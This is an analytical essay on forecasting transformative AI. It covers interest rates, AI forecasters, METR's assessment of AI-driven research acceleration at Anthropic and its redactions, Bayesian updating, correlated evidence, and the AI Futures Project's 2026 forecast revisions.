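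Astral Codex Ten describes two views among forecasting experts about what the repeated errors mean. One is that people underestimated AI from 2022 to 2026 in a single large, correlated mistake, which even good forecasters will sometimes make. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the next forecasts to be too low as well. The other view is that forecasters' usual method, which starts from a base rate and adjusts it slightly, does not suit AI. If that is right, they should rely more on explanations such as scaling laws. A few more years of forecasts about several different aspects of AI would help to decide between these views.

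### Market prices as forecasts

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that expectations of transformative AI should appear in long-term interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases, lenders would demand higher interest. A standard formula for the case of rapid growth is

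real interest rate = impatience + σ × growth rate

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and σ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 15% gives 16%. When Chow and his co-authors first published the argument in January 2023, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only about 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

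The same formula shows how confident investors would have to be before rates moved much. Suppose growth either stays at 2% or rises permanently to 15% after ten years.

| Probability of the rise | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was very likely. But they are weak evidence of whether investors saw a 10% chance or no chance, because other influences on interest rates can easily exceed 0.3 percentage points.

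There are other objections. If people expected AI to lower wages and make capital more valuable, they might save *more* to own capital before this happened, which would push interest rates down. Most savers would also have no reason to expect higher incomes if a few owners received nearly all the gains. And investors can be slow to react to something unfamiliar. American share prices, for example, reached a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after the coronavirus had begun to spread outside China.

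A few investors who disagree with the market may not be able to correct bond prices. Someone who expects interest rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may have to wait years for other investors to change their minds. The profits would also be less useful if transformative AI had already made everyone rich, and useless if it had killed everyone. Interest rates mostly reflect what typical investors believe, so they are best treated as another survey whose respondents have money at stake.

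Spending on AI is even harder to interpret. For example, a $1 billion stake in an AI company might be worth $20 billion if AI automated most office work and $500 million otherwise. An investor would then break even on average if the chance of automation were just 2.6%. Others may invest because they expect ordinary profits from useful software, or because they fear losing customers to a competitor. High investment does show that companies will have more computing power, which is relevant to forecasts that depend on computing power, but it isn't separate evidence that transformative AI will follow.

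### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the best ones equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters still beat AI systems in a 2026 tournament on the website Metaculus, with questions such as the price of petrol in a particular month. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on some claims that AI has caught up, because researchers tested the systems on past events and information about the outcomes may have leaked into the tests.

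There is little evidence of how well either human or AI forecasters answer long-range questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the settled questions on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the point is correct. A better test would train a system only on information from several decades ago and ask it about the years since. Until someone does this successfully, an AI system's date for transformative AI deserves no special authority. Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. When researchers told them to assume that progress would be fast, they gave higher numbers on every question about AI.

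## Weighing evidence from inside AI companies

The companies doing AI research hold much of the best evidence on whether AI is speeding it up. Anthropic and OpenAI know how their unreleased models perform, how much computing power they use and what work they give to AI, while outsiders mostly see finished products. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes the pace of progress hard for outsiders to judge. The companies also decide what to measure and publish, and they stand to gain or lose from how people interpret the results.

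### Why a company might want a high figure or a low one

A high figure can attract investors, customers and staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest offering ever. A high figure can also support a political argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and his case is stronger if progress is accelerating.

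A low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research might help a company avoid regulation, or stay below a danger threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

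The public sentence was true of that indicator, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

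This means that readers can't correct for a company's interests just by assuming that its figures are too high. It doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its wording to look safer.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, is a much more detailed study. It describes work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, staff numbers and Anthropic's own estimates of technical progress, and they interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

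The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

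People who cite this study to argue for an early date usually rely on four claims: that scores rose faster, that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, that AI caused most of it, and that it will continue. METR had good evidence that scores rose faster, but much weaker evidence about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

### Whether progress really sped up

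METR's staff thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder over time and depends heavily on computing power. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are less likely to read a result into ambiguous data when they expected a different one. Even so, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

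The measured acceleration depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. The recent rate would be 1.9 times the earlier one. If the true earlier rate was 14 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.4.

METR did get 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores are the misleading ones. METR also lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration.

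The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all the alternative analyses METR tried. This range is wider than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Readers who see only the interval could easily conclude that METR had ruled out a small acceleration.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because METR added unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

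Including unreleased models makes sense, since the question is how fast the company is progressing, but the dates have to be comparable. If someone dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, three months before release, that alone would make an ordinary year of progress look like 15 months' worth, a ratio of 1.25.

Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and other multi-step work than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He prefers Anthropic's index because programming matters more than mathematics for automating AI research.

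But these are largely tasks that a computer or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. However, METR also says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The study is therefore good evidence of faster progress on tasks with clear answers, but only modest evidence of faster progress on everything a superhuman AI researcher would need to do.

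### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. This was a fairly direct check, because METR saw Anthropic's records of that computing power. But Anthropic's training runs may still have been growing at their usual rate, which would have contributed to progress.

Ruling out one cause of an acceleration doesn't show that AI caused it. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, run more experiments, obtained better data or found a better method. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities to reasoning models, which people could have developed without AI doing any of the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

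The 80% figure is easy to misread. If it means that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, and Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The table shows how this result changes with METR's two uncertain numbers.

| Current pace compared with the past | AI's share of the extra speed | Speed-up from AI |
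|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |

Estimating AI's share of Anthropic's progress in 2026 requires knowing how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. METR had to estimate that from interviews, internal data and judgement. The researchers it interviewed said that AI was mainly helping people, though they saw "signs of life" of AI making important contributions by itself.

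Experiments could provide better evidence, but they are becoming harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two METR experiments that tried to measure how AI affects experienced programmers' productivity. In the first, with data from February to June 2025, programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools. A second experiment began that August, but more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. The researchers also couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

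### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in its conclusion. That understanding may well have changed again with more time, so METR's failure to find obstacles is only modest evidence that there are none.

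Continued progress is also a weaker claim than continued acceleration. If Anthropic keeps working at twice its old pace, it will make as much progress in the next two years as it used to make in four. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it will make as much as it used to make in six. One year of faster growth can't show which is more likely. METR says only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. Zvi says that a "naive extrapolation" could put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, but such an extrapolation assumes that AI caused the speedup and that its effect will keep growing.

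### What Anthropic removed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key measures of progress during training, estimates of improvements in methods, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

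METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that concern METR. Brinsa complains that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report. He thinks Congress should obtain the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it use a subpoena.

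McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a competitor would benefit from knowing which methods had produced the largest gains. But readers need the same information to judge whether AI caused those gains. Zvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it, so readers should treat the missing pages as testimony from METR and give them as much weight as METR's reliability and independence justify.

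There are good reasons to trust METR. It is funded by donations, and it publicly criticised the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose access to companies for doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But Anthropic controlled what METR could see. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

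McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. That analysis could fill some gaps, but it would not independently confirm METR's findings if it used the same data.

### How other company figures compare

Second to METR's study, the most useful company evidence is the OpenAI data on real research tasks that Naam compared with benchmarks. These data measure whether work got done, and OpenAI has published results, including some unflattering ones, for more than one date. However, the company still decided which tasks to count and what to publish.

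**Research that AI leads.** In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a share of tasks does not translate directly into speed. If AI did a typical 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if AI did only the easiest 26%, and larger if it also helped with the other tasks.

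**Code written by AI.** Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. Such figures are easy to collect and show that programmers use AI heavily, but they are weak evidence about the pace of research. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines from an AI system might have done the job better in two hundred lines without it. Even an eightfold increase in good code would not mean eight times as much research, since researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results.

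In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains differ from the company's overall gain.

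Such a number is a poor measure of how much faster the company works overall. Suppose a project needs 10 days of staff work and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, the project takes 10.8 days instead of 20, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If AI makes them only three times as fast, the project speeds up 1.5 times. The polls therefore don't contradict METR's estimate, and even if staff exaggerated their own speedup fourfold, the project's speedup would change only modestly.

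People can also misjudge their own productivity. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment took about 20% longer with AI but believed that it had made them faster. METR (2026) later used a survey to try to separate speed from value. For example, someone might use AI to quickly finish several small jobs that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing, and then report a large gain in speed even though the team benefited little.

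The details of a survey also matter. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the wording of a later survey and how long people had spent answering. Results from different surveys also can't simply be joined into a trend. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, describes a survey in which 132 engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, but that answer can't be converted into a figure comparable with "12 times as productive".

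### Questions to ask about company evidence

1. Who chose the measure, and when? A company that tracks many things can publish whichever looks best. A measure deserves more trust if the company committed to it in advance and keeps reporting it when the results are disappointing. If outsiders tried other measures or baselines, look at the full range of their results.

2. Who saw the raw data? Someone who sees only a summary can't tell whether it leaves out failed models or inconvenient months. Check whether outside evaluators could choose what to examine, and whether the company withdrew anything after they had started.

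3. What did the company withhold? A good report lists the kinds of evidence it leaves out and says which conclusions depend on them. Try assuming that the hidden evidence is neutral. METR's finding that scores rose faster would lose little, because the published index supports it, but its estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration would be little more than a guess.

4. Could the result have been published if it had gone the other way? METR was free to share its main conclusions, whereas a company can quietly drop a staff poll with a dull result. Suppose an analysis has an 80% chance of showing a speed-up if AI is accelerating research and a 30% chance if it isn't. A single analysis that the company has promised to publish gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If the company runs three independent analyses and announces a speed-up when any of them shows one, the chances are 99% and 66%, and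 the ratio falls to 1.5.

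## Combining the evidence and revising the forecast

A forecaster who has checked the relevant trends, base rates, theories, models and expert opinions still has to combine them into a single probability. The result depends on the starting probability, how much of the evidence overlaps, and how the forecaster responds to new evidence.

### The burden of proof

Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a maxim popularized by Carl Sagan. Karnofsky reacted the same way at first. He thinks this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, people think of the huge number of start-ups that were not. They therefore start with a low prior, and she needs evidence strong enough to overcome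 it.

Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. His preferred starting point was 1 in 1,000, so he accepts a burden of proof. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence that is about 176 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

He argues that transformative AI this century is less extraordinary than it sounds. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he thinks it can't keep growing at today's rate for more than about another 80 centuries. People have been trying to build AI for less than a century, so the next few decades will include a large share of all the work ever done on it. He also disputes that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI and been wrong. A review he cites found that such hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s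 was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

The claim about the most important century is also much stronger than a forecast of transformative AI. It requires that humans stop being the main force in world events, and that whatever replaces them can build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. So a sceptic can't apply the tiny prior for the whole claim to transformative AI alone.

A sceptic's best reply is that most of Karnofsky's signs of an unusual century were already present in 1926. Economic growth and scientific progress were unprecedented then too, and the next hundred years passed without transformative AI. These signs therefore give little reason to favour this century over the last one. The main difference is that people are now building AI, and the two sides disagree about how much that should raise the probability. A reasonable prior for a whole century also can't justify a high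 probability for next year.

The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise the probability of AGI to 50%, starting from the results of Davidson's method and Laplace's rule.

| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100, Davidson's central estimate | 20% | 4 |
| AGI by 2036, Laplace's rule | 12% | 7 |
| AGI by 2036, first-year probability of 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
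| AGI within a year, first-year probability of 1/300 | 0.27% | 369 |

Two people can therefore agree about every measurement of AI and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. If one requires a ratio of 7 and the other a ratio of 37, another benchmark result will not settle their disagreement, and they need to discuss why they chose different priors. Even a ratio of 369 is possible, since six independent findings with a ratio of 3 each would give 729, but findings about AI are rarely that independent.

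### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a claim has a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and two independent findings support it with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2. The odds become 6 to 4, so the probability is 60%. If the second finding only repeats the first, it adds nothing, so the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability is 43%.

Most cases fall in between. The forecaster has to estimate how much more likely the second finding would be if the claim were true than if it were false, given the first finding. If that ratio is 1.3, the probability of the claim is 49%.

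Readers can easily miss that different experts are repeating the same finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes recent warnings from Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. METR's study of Anthropic was the largest influence on Kokotajlo's new forecast, and Cotra now works at METR. Zvi describes Christiano's predictions as a reaction to the same study. All three have knowledge of their own, but treating their warnings as three separate pieces of evidence would largely mean counting one study three times.

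### How many forecasts is a group of forecasts worth?

Averaging several estimates helps because their errors partly cancel out. If all the estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, then

effective number of estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. If each is typically wrong by five years, the average of ten independent estimates would be wrong by about 1.6 years, but the average of these ten would be wrong by about 4. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

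Nobody knows how correlated the errors in forecasts of transformative AI are, since there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with. Agreement between forecasts doesn't show that their errors are correlated, because the forecasts could all be right. But people can look for shared sources, and METR's work is the most common one. Naam points out that well-known charts predicting an imminent takeoff often use METR's concept of a time horizon and the same data. The original *AI 2027* forecasts did, and so does one of the three methods in the current AI Futures Model. Naam also reproduces a chart in which Todd estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd used Anthropic's capability index, but converting its scores into hours depends on METR's earlier measurements.

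Forecasts can also share a structure. METR describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the two should not count as separate confirmations of a date.

The same caution applies to Sarma and colleagues' finding that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat this as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods are different, but the people answering surveys and trading in markets have seen the same new AI systems and often the same published forecasts. The shift is still informative, though less so than three independent changes would be.

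A practical solution is to record the original source of each piece of evidence, group the pieces that share a source, and assign one likelihood ratio to each group. OpenAI's results on its own staff's tasks and METR's time horizons belong in different groups, which is one reason Naam's comparison is valuable even to someone who rejects his conclusion.

### Averaging, weighting or keeping forecasts apart

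The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities of arrival by each date. This is better than averaging the dates. If one forecaster is confident of arrival around 2028 and another of arrival around 2060, the average date is 2044, which both think unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives about a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and little increase until the 2050s, which reflects their disagreement.

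Averaging forecasts makes sense when the forecasters have seen much the same evidence and nobody knows whose judgement is best. Averaging is too cautious when they have different evidence. Suppose two people begin at 20% and each finds an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each arrives at 43%, so their average is also 43%. But someone who knew both results would multiply the ratios and arrive at 69%.

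Forecasters can also give some methods more weight than others. In August 2026, each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters chose how much weight to give the methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. They gave uplift the most weight, mainly because it's clearer how much uplift would correspond to an automated coder. This is a good kind of reason because it doesn't depend on the date the method produces.

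Past results can change the weights too. If two models start with equal weight, and an event happens that one gave a 20% chance and the other 4%, their weights become 83% and 17%. Because a single surprising event can shift the weights this much, it is worth checking that it really happened.

Forecasts should stay separate if they predict different events, assume different conditions, or depend on an unresolved question. Averaging a date for a superhuman AI researcher with a date for AGI, for example, wouldn't produce a date for either. If one model assumes that a chip shortage will limit research and another assumes it won't, it's more useful to report what follows from each assumption and how likely each one is. Someone who learns more about chips can then change only that probability.

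### Three revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, and explained why each time. The table shows how the medians of its two longest-serving forecasters changed.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 |
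| November | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 to 2027 | About 2030 to 2027 |

In April, the AI Futures Project switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new results showed time horizons growing quickly, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They could have specified this change in advance, for example by promising to use the faster trend if the next three models stayed on it.

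Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change would have been harder to specify in advance, though he could have named a project that would impress him if an AI system completed it. He may also have counted some of the model's abilities twice, because its long time horizon had already brought his date forward by helping to shorten the estimated doubling time.

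In August, the forecasters added the methods based on uplift and revenue, and allowed for the time needed to train a new model before an improvement in software takes effect. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI systems develop research taste, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Even without knowing which methods they would add, the forecasters could have published rules beforehand for admitting new methods and weighting them, which would have made it harder to prefer methods that gave a familiar answer.

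The forecasters also influenced each other. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey data suggested that coding uplift was doubling about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. That may well have improved his forecast, but an average of his forecast and Lifland's would count some of Lifland's opinion twice.

The forecast's conditions also changed in August. The forecasters had not previously made clear whether they were allowing for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, and only some of them were. They decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. This was an improvement, but it makes the April and August medians less comparable, and the forecasters could have settled the conditions before publishing either.

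Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's November study as showing that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They responded partly by keeping only the model's simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI's effect in May to have been a factor of 1.2, the median date became later, because this implied that the effect was growing more slowly. The simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these also used METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

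Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but it treats the observation as correct. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration had been only 1.3 times, and it was less sure about AI's share. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1.7 figure has a 70% chance of being about right and a 30% chance of being much too high. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Filtering also relied on a small and unusual set of simulations. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

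This revision would have been the easiest to specify in advance. The August model already included simulations with a 1.7-fold effect, so the forecasters could have published the date they would forecast if someone measured an effect of that size. Readers could then have challenged that date before anyone knew the result of METR's study.

### Was the November change too large, or too late?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are "updating too quickly". He had earlier written an explanation of METR's study that largely supported its findings, but he became less comfortable with that position. He mainly objects to the 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, so its study provides no evidence on whether automated researchers would still lack the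 data to master medicine or management.

This is a strong objection to greatly raising the probability of top-expert-dominating AI. Faster AI research means the obstacle would start to matter sooner, but it isn't evidence that the obstacle is small.

Tadepalli also thinks a growing supply of computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, which is a different use of the same chips. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that other causes, such as a research breakthrough or a rush of hiring, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. A steadily growing budget for experiments could explain that. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis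 did not determine how much was due to AI.

The odds formula shows why the cause matters. Suppose a forecaster gave a superhuman AI researcher a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, and thought METR's result had a 70% chance of occurring if one was going to arrive that year. If the result had only a 15% chance of occurring otherwise, the probability of arrival in 2027 rises to 67%. If extra experiments could easily have produced the same result, so that it had a 30% chance of occurring otherwise, the probability rises only to 50%.

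Zvi makes the opposite complaint, that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study. He thinks anyone who made a major change to their forecast in November had probably made a mistake before then.

A forecaster can make a large update without having made a mistake, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about 4% of the time. It was also reasonable to trust METR more than a company's statement about itself. But people who had dismissed the company's statements should ask whether they had a good reason. Those who had already partly believed the statements should have updated less in November, because METR was partly confirming what they had already taken into account.

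The direction of past revisions can also help show whether forecasters are reacting too slowly. If a forecaster expects her next revision to move the date earlier, she should move it now. All three of the project's revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, but three are too few to show that the forecasters were reacting too slowly, especially as the corrections to the original *AI 2027* model had moved Lifland's date later. Several surprising results in one year can also cause revisions in the same direction.

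### Deciding in advance what would change a forecast

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by writing down what they expect before the evidence arrives. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Besides recording such expectations, a forecaster needs to say how each result would change the main forecast.

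A good indicator has a threshold, a deadline and a named source, so that nobody can argue later about whether it was met. The forecaster then estimates how likely the indicator is to be met if the main claim is true, and how likely if the claim is false. These two probabilities determine how to revise the forecast, whether or not the indicator is met.

The example below begins with a 40% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2029. All the likelihoods are illustrative, not estimates from any study.

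| Observation by October 2027 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio if it happens | New probability if it happens | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that a leading company's models are still improving at least twice as fast as before October 2025 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% | 28% |
| OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 70% of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its staff give them | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 63% | 19% |
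| METR's researchers find at least half of a set of AI-designed evaluations useful | 50% | 10% | 5 | 77% | 27% |

The last observation would raise the forecast most because it would be the most surprising if the claim were false. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October 2026, so reaching 70% would be impressive. But many people who expect a later date would also expect rapid progress on such tasks. Failing to reach 70% would therefore lower the forecast almost as much as reaching it would raise it.

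A forecaster can check such a table for mistakes by averaging the new probabilities, weighting each by the chance of the observation that leads to it. The first observation has a 42% chance, so the average is 0.42 × 57% + 0.58 × 28%, or about 40%, which matches the starting probability. If the average were higher than the starting probability, the forecaster would be expecting, on average, to become more confident.

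One better model could cause all three observations, so they are not independent. Multiplying the three ratios would give 25 and raise the probability to 94%, which is almost certainly too high. After the first result arrives, the forecaster should re-estimate the other two ratios given that result. She should also decide in advance what to do if the source changes its test or stops publishing, since a company might do so because the results were disappointing.

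### Which signals to watch

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and sudden jumps is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They also think three inputs have predictive value: trends in computing power, because they follow from the economics of hardware; investment, because investors have money at stake; and scaling laws, because they have held up in practice. For frequent monitoring, they suggest time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They would rather combine several imperfect signals than search for a definitive one.

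One report ranks AI research first among the signals. This makes sense for anyone concerned about an intelligence explosion, because forecasting one from the other signals requires more assumptions. Investment probably deserves less weight than the report gives it, since a small chance of enormous returns can be enough to attract investors. The ranking is a judgement rather than the result of a test, and the report says that language models drafted most of its text.

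One suggested trigger for rethinking a late forecast is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index of research led by Claude reached 26% in August, so a company could soon claim to have passed that threshold. Anyone using the trigger should decide beforehand who will measure it and whether "led by AI, with human supervision" counts.

Sarma and colleagues mainly advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing how likely it is. Officials could similarly write plans for AGI arriving within two years, within ten years or much later, and look for measures that would help in several of these scenarios. The researchers also recommend basing each measure on the evidence relevant to it. For example, officials could tighten security when AI systems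 acquire dangerous abilities and expand support for workers when they see jobs disappearing.

### When a small probability is enough

A government can have good reason to prepare for an early date without believing that it will happen. The simplest rule is to take a precaution if

probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ damage it would prevent

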